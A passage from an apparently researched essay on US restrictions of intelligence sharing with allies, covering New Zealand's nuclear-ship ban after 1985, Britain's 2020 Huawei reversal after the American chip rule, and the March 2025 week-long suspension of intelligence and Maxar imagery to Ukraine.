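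The cuts fell hardest on defence intelligence. New Zealand's chief of defence staff, Sir Ewan Jamieson, later wrote that the flow of information from the United States had been "terminated". For someone in his position that was probably close to the truth, because Washington had closed the military channels. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, a critical American paper of the period, also listed withdrawal from military intelligence-sharing agreements among the most important sanctions. Even in defence, the break was incomplete. *‘U.S. links continue’*, a 1989 report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described American naval orders from October 1988 that still assigned New Zealand a part in controlling merchant shipping in wartime.

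New Zealand also lost most finished reports based on human sources, along with most American assessments. The Australian journalist Greg Sheridan, whom Battersby and Ball quote, found this still true in 2006. By then New Zealand received nothing about military operations unless it was taking part, as in Afghanistan. Australian agencies had to seat American and New Zealand liaison officers in separate sections and brief them separately, and a new category of document appeared, marked "four eyes only".

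Originator control stopped Australia and Britain from giving New Zealand American material, but they could still share intelligence they had collected themselves. On 13 February 1985, as reports of an American cutoff spread, Australia's foreign minister, Bill Hayden, publicly defended his country's right to keep exchanging intelligence with New Zealand, according to a broadcast transcript in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* folders. The historian Richard Aldrich says the Australian and British signals agencies did their best to subvert the American ban. New Zealand was used to relying on the two countries, because its signals staff had dealt with the Americans through them until 1980, when Washington approved direct relations between the NSA and the GCSB.

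The agencies had reason to protect the arrangement. Hanson recalled "powerful voices in Washington" calling for a complete break and credited the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, with arguing against it. Faurer worried that a break would damage the whole five-nation system. American agencies probably softened Kissinger's 1973 order for similar reasons, but the evidence for New Zealand is much better because it includes the GCSB's own annual report.

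In March 1986, more than a year after the supposed severance, New Zealand was still a member of the signals partnership, but its place was not secure. That month the American ambassador, Paul Cleveland, told a New Zealand minister, David Caygill, that the five countries had never spied on each other, and that if New Zealand went ahead with its policies "we will not be able to trust you". Caygill took this as a hint that the Americans might start spying on New Zealand. In its 2006 cable, the embassy defended Cleveland as having raised a concern when he did not know whether New Zealand would be expelled from the partnership.

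### A warning to other allies

Shultz told Reagan in a memo that the measures were unlikely in themselves to change New Zealand's policy. He hoped they would encourage domestic public pressure on Lange and send "a substantial signal" to places where the United States needed defence cooperation more. He warned against petulance, which would let Lange cast the Americans as bullies and would upset Australia.

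Morton said that people at the Pentagon spoke of the "New Zealand disease" and feared it could spread to Norway or Denmark. Glassman remembered the sanctions as a lesson for Europe and Japan. Japan was the most delicate case because its policy barred nuclear weapons from its soil, yet much of the US Seventh Fleet used its ports. Both governments avoided openly asking what those ships carried. Hensley quotes Paul Wolfowitz, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, as saying that any comparison between New Zealand and Japan made the department's Japan desk "leave the ground".

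No other American ally went on to enforce a ban as New Zealand did. This is consistent with the sanctions having worked as a deterrent, but the allies Washington worried about most had strong reasons of their own not to enforce a ban. Japan risked losing the alliance on which its defence rested. Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, had publicly committed his country to accepting American ships in August 1984, six months before the sanctions. The sanctions may have helped leaders like Hawke overcome opposition from the anti-nuclear wings of their own parties, as Shultz hoped, but that effect is the hardest to measure.

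Even Australia's role is unclear. Glassman said the Australians pushed very hard for action because they feared New Zealand's example would spread to their own Labor Party. According to Hensley, Hawke thought Lange a "buffoon" but urged Shultz to avoid retaliation and keep New Zealand involved. Both accounts could be right if Hawke advised restraint early and his government hardened its position as the dispute continued.

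In New Zealand the pressure failed, as Shultz had predicted. The October 1985 directive put the American security guarantee under review and called for recommendations on further action if the ban became law. Lange introduced a bill that December. By ADST's account, the United States suspended its treaty obligation to New Zealand on 17 September 1986, without waiting for parliament to vote. Having carried out its largest remaining threat, it had little left with which to stop the bill, and the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act passed in 1987. Under the Act a prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The Americans don't have to declare anything, but the original problem remains because approving a visit would amount to announcing that the ship carried no nuclear weapons.

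Lange had predicted that sanctions would feed nationalism. The ban did become harder to reverse, though the French bombing of the Rainbow Warrior probably hardened opinion as much as American pressure did. In 2006 Jim Anderton, a minister, told the NZ Herald that every significant party in the country upheld the ban.

### The cost, and the station at Waihopai

Lange pretended not to care about losing the intelligence. Glassman recalled him joking that without it he would have more time to read the comics in parliament. In public, though, he called the measures "serious and, to some degree, damaging". The officials who handled the material were more upset, and one of them, brought to Washington to hear about the sanctions, began to sob.

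Most obviously, New Zealand's armed forces lost large exercises with the Americans and places at US military schools. It is much harder to establish what warnings the country lost. The GCSB seems to have had no advance notice of the *Rainbow Warrior* bombing or of the 1987 coup in Fiji. Some New Zealand intelligence officials suspected that the Americans had known about the French plot and kept quiet. Battersby and Ball consider the question unresolved, but they point out that French intelligence was practised at covert operations and would have been difficult to detect. Such suspicion is itself harmful, because after a cutoff an ally cannot tell whether its partner failed to see a threat or chose not to mention it.

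The GCSB also acknowledged that its own stations could not make up for a complete loss of American help with collection. The government raised the agency's budget and let it hire more staff. In 1987 ministers approved a station at Waihopai, in the South Island, to intercept satellite communications, and it opened in September 1989. Lange presented it as making New Zealand self-reliant in intelligence.

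Waihopai did not make New Zealand independent. The GCSB had first considered satellite interception in 1979, and Hager argues that officials always meant the station to serve the Five Eyes network and misled Lange about it. By his account, it was fully part of the partners' shared satellite interception system by 1994. Aldrich says New Zealand agreed to host the station in return for the NSA's quiet help in getting round the ban. Kerbaj says the NSA funded it, while Richelson and Ball describe a New Zealand project with Australian assistance. On any of these accounts, Waihopai gave New Zealand more to offer the other four members. That probably protected its place in the partnership better than self-sufficiency would have, which a country of 3.5 million people could not have afforded.

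### How sharing came back

The thaw took years and came in stages. In August 2005 Washington let New Zealand join a naval exercise off Singapore. AFP's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005) reported this as a break in a twenty-year freeze. That November the GCSB's director, Warren Tucker, who had phoned Wellington from NSA headquarters in 1985 to say that his position was safe, visited an NSA site in Colorado. An internal NSA newsletter, published in The Intercept's *GCSB Director Visits Denver* (2018), called the visit historic.

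Battersby and Ball date New Zealand's full return to intelligence sharing to 2006. But according to a leaked American cable written in January 2010 to brief Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, the intelligence relationship was "fully restored" on 29 August 2009 (RNZ, 2010). The two dates may describe different channels, with signals cooperation returning to normal first and the remaining restrictions ending three years later. The cable is stronger evidence for the final step because it gave the American government's own position within months of the event.

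New Zealand did not give up its ban in return. It had sent troops to Afghanistan, and Battersby and Ball think the two countries' intelligence interests had converged again as new technology extended what the GCSB could collect. It was also Washington that proposed a new defence relationship, in October 2007, and by the following February its embassy was uneasy that Wellington had not replied, according to cables quoted in the NZ Herald.

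Both governments agreed to keep the restoration secret. Clinton mentioned it at a press conference in October 2009, and three months later her officials reminded her to treat it as "no comment". The Otago Daily Times' *Key defends secrecy around closer US ties* reported that New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, said only that his government did not discuss national security. The Americans had an obvious reason for discretion, because they had punished New Zealand as an example to others and were now restoring its access with the nuclear-ship ban still in place. Military relations took longer to recover. In 2012, twenty-seven years after the Buchanan dispute, the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, lifted the ban on New Zealand warships visiting American bases.

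## Britain's Huawei decision of 2020

In 2019 and 2020, American officials publicly threatened to limit intelligence sharing with Britain over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Unlike Kissinger's quarrel with London in 1973, the dispute never led to a cutoff. Britain let Huawei into its new mobile networks in January 2020, but reversed course six months later, after the United States had moved to cut Huawei off from the chips in its equipment. The evidence supports the view that American control over chip technology, rather than the intelligence threat, led Britain to ban purchases of new Huawei equipment. Britain's promise to remove the old equipment owed more to a revolt by Conservative MPs.

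### The warnings of 2019

Huawei had supplied British networks since 2003. By 2019 operators were starting to build 5G networks, and only three big companies were selling them the radio equipment: Huawei, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. British officials had always treated Huawei as a risk because they assumed that Beijing could compel it to spy. They dealt with the risk by inspecting its products at a centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, but it worked under the direction of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on protecting British networks.

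In late April 2019 Robert Strayer, a senior cyber official at the State Department, warned allies that using Huawei in any part of a 5G network was a risk. He said that if they did so, Washington would "have to reassess the ability for us to share information" with them, according to Reuters' *US to rethink cooperation with allies who use Huawei*.

President Trump undercut the warning within weeks. On a visit to London in June, he said he saw "absolutely no limitations" on intelligence sharing with Britain, TechCentral reported. Earlier that week, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had asked allies to do nothing that would restrict America's ability to share sensitive information.

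### The January decision

The American warnings intensified as the British decision approached. According to Business Insider, American officials told their British counterparts that "Donald Trump is watching closely". On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in Britain's networks. Raab, in *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, told MPs that Britain would exclude "high risk" suppliers from the most sensitive network functions, critical national infrastructure and sensitive sites. Those suppliers could have a share of up to 35 percent elsewhere in the network.

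The Commons Defence Committee later examined the decision in *The Security of 5G* (2020). The cap limited Huawei to 35 percent of an operator's base stations and 35 percent of its traffic, and operators had three years to comply. Emily Taylor, an internet policy specialist who gave evidence, thought the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share. The NCSC called the figure a judgement, not a scientific calculation. The US threat probably had little to do with Huawei's exclusion from the core, since BT, the largest British operator, had announced in 2018 that it would remove Huawei from its own core network.

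The plan assumed that operators could confine a risky supplier to the edge of the network, meaning the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core is the hardware and software that process and store sensitive data. Critics argued that 5G erases the difference because it gets its speed by doing more computing close to the user, which moves sensitive work to the edge. Ian Levy of the NCSC accepted that 5G disperses sensitive functions more widely but maintained that engineers could still group and isolate them. American, Australian and Japanese experts disagreed, according to the Republican senator Tom Cotton. The NCSC pointed out that the governments that had banned Chinese suppliers had published no technical detail to support the bans.

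Britain had published far more, some of it unflattering. In 2019 the board overseeing the Banbury centre said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei in the long term. But the board was complaining about poor engineering, which would have been a problem wherever operators put the equipment.

Sharing intelligence with Britain had not necessarily become dangerous, even if the Americans were right about the risk of Huawei equipment in 5G networks. Raab said GCHQ had "categorically confirmed" that the design of the public 5G network had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data. That data travels over separate, encrypted networks with no Huawei equipment. The Defence Committee accepted this point, although it considered Huawei a significant security risk.

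Cotton described a more concrete American worry to the Defence Sub-Committee in its *Oral evidence* (2020) of 2 June. Ground crews at US bases in England arm fighters using special lanyards sent from America by commercial shippers. If the shippers' network ran on Huawei equipment, Chinese hackers might find the shipments and cancel them. This is a reason to worry about basing aircraft in Britain, but a poor reason to stop sending intercepts to GCHQ.

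### How the threat faded

In London two days after the decision, Pompeo still called the Chinese Communist Party the central threat of the age, but said of the intelligence relationship, "it is strong, it will remain". Senator Lindsey Graham, however, warned that the decision could jeopardise both intelligence sharing and a trade agreement (Driscoll, 2020, *Huawei threatens the US-UK 'special relationship'*). Cotton introduced a bill to stop the United States sharing intelligence with countries that used Huawei in their 5G networks. Trump berated Johnson in a phone call in early February.

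The US retreated most clearly on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. Robert Blair, Trump's envoy for international telecommunications policy, promised "no erosion of our overall intelligence sharing operation with the Brits", according to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Drops Threat to Curb U.K. Intelligence Access on Huawei* (2020). He also claimed that the US had never threatened to restrict British access, which is hard to reconcile with Strayer's remarks in April. He qualified the promise, adding that the US would take "a hard look" at how the policy affected its handling of information.

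Other officials repeated the threat after Blair spoke. On 16 February Richard Grenell, the US ambassador to Germany, wrote on Twitter that Trump had just phoned him from Air Force One and wanted him to make clear that any nation choosing an untrustworthy 5G supplier would jeopardise intelligence sharing "at the highest level". Within a week Strayer repeated his warning to Britain. Germany had not yet settled its policy, and Business Insider reported that several European governments were leaning towards the British approach, so Washington had reason to keep threatening other countries after dropping the threat against Britain.

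Vinjamuri (2020), in *Britain Walks Post-Brexit Tightrope With Huawei Decision*, called the US threat to intelligence sharing hollow, because the United States gained too much from the sharing to damage it. She added that if Washington did nothing, its future threats would carry less weight. By June the US National Security Council was reviewing intelligence sharing with every partner that used Chinese equipment, but Cotton expected it to look for ways around the problem. He said the allies would always pass on warnings of imminent threats but might share signals intelligence less openly. When Kevan Jones, a Labour MP who also sat on the Intelligence and Security Committee, asked whether all this was just a threat to change British policy, Cotton said it was not.

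The US seems to have kept sharing intelligence with Britain as before. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 30 June, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, said he had seen "no change whatsoever" in the level and detail of Five Eyes sharing. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, agreed, as did Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC, who said there had been no reduction in American cooperation "yet". The ministers had every reason to be reassuring, since they were defending their own policy, but Cotton spoke only of future losses even though real ones would have helped his case.

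### The chip rule of May 2020

While the threat to intelligence sharing faded, the United States found another way to stop Huawei. In May 2019 it had put the company on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying listed foreign firms with controlled American technology without a licence. The listing did less damage than Washington hoped. Foreign-made goods were generally exempt if American technology made up no more than 25 percent of them, and Huawei had stockpiled many of the parts that were covered. It also replaced American chips with ones designed by its subsidiary, HiSilicon.

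But HiSilicon's engineers designed those chips with American software, and factories outside the United States made them with American machines. On 15 May 2020 Washington extended its export law to cover both steps. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced that a foreign factory using certain American equipment would need a US licence to send Huawei any chip made to a Huawei design. The amount of American technology in the chip no longer mattered. Factories had 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

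Huawei could no longer count on the chips in the equipment it sold to British operators, although neither the seller nor the buyers were American. The NCSC set out what might happen next in an analysis published that July, and found no outcome it could accept or expect:

- Huawei could break American law, which it promised not to do and which Britain would not tolerate.
- It could redesign its products around standard chips from other companies. The NCSC doubted that Huawei's engineers could do this safely, and thought Washington could easily block it too.
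- It could rebuild the whole chain of chip design and manufacture without American technology, a job the NCSC would normally expect to take decades.
- Washington could relent, which seemed unlikely.

The rule also disabled Britain's safeguard, the inspection centre in Banbury. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List. As the NCSC understood the rule, Huawei could no longer send the centre the affected equipment or the designs inspectors needed to check it. While this restriction lasted, Britain's plan for managing Huawei was "not viable". The NCSC began working with Huawei to move the centre into a separate company.

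The British took this threat much more seriously than the one over intelligence. The NCSC thought it highly likely that if the rule failed, Washington would keep changing it until it worked. No British minister had spoken that way about losing American intelligence. American behaviour explains the difference: Trump, Pompeo and Blair had all said that sharing would continue, while the Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions on Huawei after its first attempt fell short. The United States could also enforce the chip rule without losing any of the intelligence it received from Britain.

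The Commerce Department did not mention Britain in its announcement and said the purpose was to stop Huawei from evading the earlier listing. Wallace, however, told MPs that Washington had designed the new sanctions "in a smarter way" to put countries that used Huawei under greater pressure. Both accounts are plausible, since a rule that ruined Huawei's products would also give every customer a strong reason to stop using them.

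### The July reversal

The government ordered a new review on 24 May, nine days after the chip rule. It announced the result on 14 July in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Dowden said the January and July decisions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT thought it could meet the new rules within the £500 million it had already set aside for the January ones.

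When an MP asked what was new, Dowden cited the American sanctions, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020). The NCSC's record makes that explanation hard to dismiss, even though it suited a government that wanted to avoid admitting a mistake. The agency had also reviewed its advice after the 2019 listing and concluded that it could still manage the risk, so it did not change its position every time Washington imposed sanctions. In July it recommended letting Huawei keep selling fibre broadband equipment for a short time, rather than a total ban, because only one other large supplier existed. The government broadly agreed. That exception would have been of little use to ministers looking for a technical excuse to please Washington.

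The best evidence on the other side is that Johnson's plan was already in trouble before the chip rule. In March, a revolt over Huawei cut the government's majority from 80 to 24 in a vote on a different telecoms bill. On 17 April, four weeks before the Commerce Department acted, Donaldson (2020) reported in *The U.K. may not let Trump-target Huawei build part of its 5G* that, according to officials, growing Conservative opposition threatened the plan. The government still needed Parliament to pass a telecoms security bill to make its limits on Huawei binding. At the June hearing, the Conservative MP Mark Francois told Dowden that this bill was "as dead as a dodo" unless it clearly excluded Huawei. Dowden conceded that the government wanted Huawei out eventually but would not give a date.

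British opinion of China was also getting worse. Segal, in *The United Kingdom Bans Huawei From 5G Networks*, gives the deterioration over Covid-19 and Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong as much weight as the chip rule, and cites a poll in which 83 percent of respondents said they distrusted China. An expert quoted in the New Statesman said the security assessment had changed because the facts had, but that Johnson benefited because its conclusion "points in the same direction" as the pressure from his MPs.

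Dowden gave different reasons for the ban on new purchases and the 2027 deadline. His *2020 Statement on Huawei* based the ban on the NCSC's advice about the chip rule, and the deadline on the fact that MPs had "sought a commitment" to remove Huawei from 5G altogether. The NCSC had not asked for removal and was willing to go on managing the 5G equipment already in place. It warned that quickly removing Huawei from all Britain's fixed and mobile networks would be more dangerous than keeping it. Allowing seven years avoided most of that danger. Seven years was also roughly the upper end of the equipment's working life, as Levy had described it to MPs, so operators would have replaced much of it by then anyway.

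Without the chip rule, Johnson would probably still have had to give the rebels a removal date to get his bill through. But operators could have kept buying Huawei equipment until then, up to the cap, and the NCSC would have had no reason to abandon its view that cyber security alone did not justify a complete ban. The American rule therefore led to an earlier and stricter ban than the MPs would have secured on their own.

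Of the possible reasons for Britain's reversal, the threat to intelligence sharing has the weakest case. Britain defied the threat when Washington was pressing it hardest, and changed policy only after Washington had largely withdrawn it. The threat may have worked indirectly by frightening MPs, but at the June hearing Francois and another Conservative critic, Bob Seely, pressed ministers on Hong Kong and the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang, and left the questions about Five Eyes to a colleague. Its influence is clearer in the Defence Committee's conclusions of October 2020. The committee accepted that shared intelligence was safe, but judged the possible damage to alliances serious enough that the government should have begun removing Huawei before the American sanctions.

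## The suspension of intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025

In March 2025 the United States withheld intelligence from Ukraine for about a week to push its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, into peace talks with Russia. Trump's first administration had dropped its threat against Britain over Huawei, but his second followed through against Ukraine. The director of the CIA confirmed the suspension on television.

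Ukraine was much more exposed than a Five Eyes member. Russia had invaded it in February 2022, it did not belong to NATO, and no treaty obliged the United States to defend it. It also had less intelligence to trade. Still, Calder Walton, a historian interviewed for the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* (2025), said Ukrainian services had given Washington important information on Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Entous and Schwirtz, in *The Spy War*, described the CIA's partnership with Ukraine as critical for both countries. But the United States could go a week without Ukrainian reports at little immediate risk, while Ukraine was under attack every night.

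### What American intelligence did for Ukraine

The most valuable American help was with targets. According to the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*, American agencies often gave Ukraine complete "strike packages" for long-range missile and drone attacks, and more general daily guidance for shorter-range weapons. The coordinates went to crews of HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that can also fire the longer-range ATACMS missile. At sea, the Americans could tell Ukraine where a Russian ship was heading so that Ukraine could send naval drones to intercept it. They also helped Ukraine recognise Russian jamming and decoys. A former US official said Ukraine could still launch long-range strikes without this support but would be "firing into the blind".

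American intelligence also gave Ukraine warning of attacks. Ukraine could operate its Patriot air defence batteries without it, but less effectively, because crews would know less about what was coming and from where. According to CNN (2025), American warnings helped Ukraine defeat a Russian airborne operation to seize key sites in Kyiv in 2022.

Pavlo Narozhny, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in New Kontinent's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, said Ukraine could find factories and oil plants by itself, but had probably needed American help to hit command centres and kill generals. A mobile headquarters is harder to target than a refinery because it may move within an hour of being photographed by a satellite.

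### From the Oval Office to Jeddah

On 28 February Zelensky came to the White House to sign an agreement on Ukraine's mineral wealth, but he and Trump quarrelled in front of television cameras, and Trump's advisers sent the Ukrainians away. On 3 March Trump met his advisers to discuss stopping aid. *The Separation* (Entous, 2025), an account based on more than 300 interviews, reports that an aide handed out a news story in which Zelensky called peace "very, very far away". The advisers recommended a one-week freeze, but Trump wanted more leverage and refused to set an end date.

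The halt to weapons began that day. The decision to stop sharing intelligence was made at the same meeting, but the agencies did not start to apply it until Wednesday, according to *UK to continue to supply intelligence to Ukraine after US cutoff* (Sabbagh and Harding, 2025). Some Ukrainian units noticed a change sooner. In the Daily Herald article, an officer fighting in Russia's Kursk region said that 3 March was the last time he had received an American coordinate for a long-range drone strike. Another officer said that for about a month at least one HIMARS group had received no targets more than about 40 miles beyond the front. That earlier restriction may have had a separate cause. Entous found that before the freeze General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, had refused to let Ukraine use its last 18 ATACMS in Kursk because he doubted that the old missiles would get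 through Russian air defences.

On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting "regrettable" and wrote to Trump that he was ready to negotiate. The next day the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed on Fox Business that the United States had paused intelligence sharing as well as weapons deliveries, and predicted that both pauses would "go away". American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, and Trump ordered aid to resume that day. On 12 March the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, confirmed that the intelligence pause had ended (Fornusek 2025, *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*).

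American agencies seem to have carried out this order faster and more fully than Kissinger's in 1973, even though many officers disliked it. A former intelligence official told CNN that officers felt they were abandoning allies on the battlefield. But the NSA did not depend on Ukraine as it did on GCHQ, so it had less reason to delay.

The Trump administration broke with precedent by openly withholding intelligence from a friendly country during an invasion. But Britain's experience in 1973 and New Zealand's in 1985 contradict the claim in Just Security's *What Just Happened* that earlier administrations of both parties took care not to use intelligence sharing as a bargaining chip.

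### What Washington demanded and what Kyiv gave

Washington's public demand was vague. When Ukraine's defence minister, Rustem Umerov, asked on 4 March what would restart the aid, his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, answered with a line the White House had written: "We need to see you taking the negotiation process seriously." The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, spoke of "confidence-building measures". Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, compared the cutoff to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention, and said more directly that the aim was to make Ukraine set out its "term sheet" for a deal.

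In the joint statement from Jeddah, quoted in *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence, as Kyiv approves* (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025), Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same. It conceded more in private. Entous describes Waltz handing Umerov a marker and telling him to draw on a map what Ukraine needed to survive. Umerov traced the existing front line, then asked for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and a strip of coast that controls access to the shipyards of Mykolaiv. An American official took this as the first sign that Zelensky would give up a fifth of the country for peace. The Ukrainians objected to American recognition of Crimea as Russian, but said they would not walk out over it.

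Reuters' *US pauses intelligence sharing with Ukraine, adding pressure for Russia peace deal* said on 5 March that the pressure "appears to have worked", citing Zelensky's letter. But Zelensky wrote the letter before Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence cutoff and before the agencies fully applied it. He was more likely responding to the quarrel and the loss of weapons. By the time of the Jeddah talks, Ukraine had lost both US weapons and intelligence, and nobody can separate the effects of the two losses. Walton calls the intelligence pause a key part of the pressure that brought Ukraine into negotiations. That is reasonable, because Ukraine had some weapons in stock but could not stockpile warnings of future attacks.

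Despite the concession, Russia refused the 30-day ceasefire proposal and insisted that any deal end Western military and intelligence support for Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's report to Congress, *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2025). The US suspension had already shown Moscow how much that support mattered.

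After the suspension, the CIA and the US military, with Trump's approval, secretly stepped up their help for Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian oil facilities, according to Entous. In November 2025, however, the administration threatened to suspend aid again unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) noted that Europe had by then filled some of the gaps in weapons, so losing American intelligence could hurt Ukraine more than losing American arms.

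### Whether missile warning stopped

Officials agreed that American targeting data had stopped, but disagreed about whether warnings of Russian attacks had stopped too. Steve Witkoff, another of Trump's envoys, said the restrictions did not cover intelligence that Ukraine needed for defence. A Ukrainian official told Sky News that they covered everything, according to Semafor's *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (2025). One source in the Daily Herald article described a narrower exemption than Witkoff's. The source said the United States would still share what Ukraine needed for "force protection", meaning the protection of troops under attack, which, read literally, would not include warning a city.

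Events that week do not show whether Ukraine was still receiving US missile warnings. Sabbagh and Harding reported that Ukrainians received a warning before a missile hit a hotel in Kryvyi Rih, killing four people, but the warning could have come from Ukraine's own radar or from a European ally. Valerii Riabykh, editor of the Ukrainian consultancy Defence Express, believed that Ukraine could no longer detect incoming Iskander-M ballistic missiles or their North Korean equivalents, but he did not say what he based this on.

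A US military official told CNN that the Americans were providing fewer surveillance flights and less satellite coverage, both of which Ukraine needed to defend its cities. This may explain the contradiction, since Washington could have kept passing on urgent warnings, as Witkoff claimed, while cutting back the surveillance that produced them. Ukraine would then have received some warnings but not others, and could not have told whether a missing warning had been withheld or never produced.

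### Kursk and the air war

During the pause, Russia broke through in Kursk, where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. The timing suggests a connection, which is plausible because Ukrainian long-range strikes had forced the Russians to keep supplies far from the front. A Ukrainian HIMARS officer predicted that without American coordinates those supplies would move closer and Russian assaults would speed up.

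But Ukraine's position in Kursk was already bad. Rob Lee, an American analyst, said at the time that Ukraine faced serious challenges there even though its lines elsewhere had steadied. Entous describes Russian and North Korean troops closing in before the freeze. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported that the North Koreans had stopped fighting in mid-January after heavy casualties and probably received more training. By March, it said, they had adapted, attacking in smaller groups and countering Ukrainian drones better. Russia had about 60,000 troops in the region, including at least 8,000 North Koreans, and would probably have driven the Ukrainians back even without the cutoff. The cutoff may have made the retreat faster or bloodier, but Fornusek was right to call its full impact unclear.

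The weapons freeze makes the effect of the intelligence suspension even harder to isolate. The American command in Europe thought Ukraine might have rationed key munitions because it feared the pause would last. If Ukrainian units fired less that week, they may have been saving ammunition rather than short of targets.

The evidence that Russia exploited the pause in its air attacks is weaker. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said that Russian forces took advantage of the pause to attack cities and infrastructure, and *What Trump’s intel pause cost Ukraine* (2025) cites a large missile and drone attack on Odesa on 8 March. But Russia launched more than 11,000 drones in the first three months of 2025, over 120 a day, so heavy raids were normal. A fall in the share of missiles that Ukraine shot down would be better evidence, but neither account reports one.

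Ukraine kept striking fixed targets during the suspension. The US Defense Intelligence Agency recorded fires after Ukrainian attacks on the Kirishi oil refinery on 7 March and on an oil depot in Chuvashia, on the Volga, on 9 March. This supports Narozhny's claim that Ukraine could find oil plants by itself, and Riabykh expected little effect on the front line for the same reason. The harm would have grown with time, as the Russians moved their depots and changed their jamming. One of CNN's sources said that a total and lasting freeze, together with the loss of American weapons and aid, would practically guarantee a Russian victory. The former officials in NBC News' *Pause in U.S. intelligence help for Ukraine will hurt but not cripple* were less pessimistic, and the suspension lasted only a week, which was too short to show who was right.

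### The satellite images from Maxar

The cutoff also covered material that was not secret. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps and analyses imagery for the US government, runs a web portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). The portal has over 400,000 users and gives US government staff and more than 55 partner countries images that the government buys from commercial satellite companies. Maxar, an American company, hosts the portal and was its main contractor at the time.

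The NGA told Breaking Defense that it had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery to comply with the administration's directive (*NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025). Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) reports that Ukrainian users received notices that Maxar had blocked their accounts "due to an administrative request". The notices told them to reset their passwords to regain access, which suggests that nobody had written a message for this kind of cutoff.

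Maxar stressed that its other customer programmes had not changed. The US government had bought the images and decided who could see them. Ukraine lost a free and convenient supply, but it could still buy images directly from commercial companies, several of which told Breaking Defense that Washington had not stopped them from photographing Ukraine. US officials can restrict such sales under a power known as "shutter control", but the same industry sources said officials had never used it to block sales of imagery abroad.

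Access began to return on 12 March, a day after the Jeddah talks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). Access was cut and restored quickly because the portal, like a hosted AI model, ran on an American company's system, where closing or reopening a partner's accounts was a routine administrative task.

### What Britain could still pass on

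Washington also moved to stop allies from passing American intelligence to Ukraine. Until March, the United States marked some reports "Rel UKR", short for "releasable to Ukraine", which let Britain and others share them. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA bans UK from sharing US intelligence data with Ukraine* (2025) cites a Daily Mail report that British intelligence agencies and military units were then ordered not to share this material. Officials quoted in New Kontinent confirmed that the United States had formally blocked its allies from passing on American intelligence. Originator control allowed the United States to do this without a new agreement.

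Superville and Klepper reported in *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine* that a spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, would not confirm whether Britain was still giving Ukraine American intelligence. But Sabbagh and Harding's sources said that Britain would keep sharing its own intelligence and analysis, and would not simply pass on what the Americans had supplied. A former British official thought this would leave Ukraine with some early warning and some ability to strike deep into Russia, though on a smaller scale than the Americans could offer.

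The rule was hard to apply. Mark Galeotti, a writer on Russian security, pointed out that many reports combine British and American material, so someone would have to separate them. France's armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised to keep sending Ukraine "sovereign intelligence" and called Britain's position "more complicated" because its agencies were so closely tied to Washington's. The integration that makes it hard for the United States to cut Britain off thus also gives Washington influence over what Britain can do for a third country.

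Some allies may have disobeyed the order. Two officials told the Financial Times, whose report New Kontinent reprinted, that governments with their own people or equipment inside Ukraine would probably keep passing on relevant American intelligence, but not the urgent, high-value intelligence needed to hit moving targets.

The allies also could not easily replace American intelligence with their own. Walton put the American share of Five Eyes intelligence at about 75 to 80 percent, a figure he described as frequently reported. He added that American missile systems depend on American data, and that nobody can simply substitute another country's data. Ben Wallace, Britain's defence secretary during the Huawei dispute, said that if he were still in office he would ask for an assessment of how vulnerable Britain was because of its reliance on American arms and intelligence.

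### The July order on the peace talks

CBS News reported on 21 August 2025 that Gabbard had signed a directive, dated 20 July, barring American agencies from sharing information on the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with the other four Five Eyes members. According to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), the directive marked all such information NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), except what was already public. It did not cover the military intelligence that Ukraine used to defend itself.

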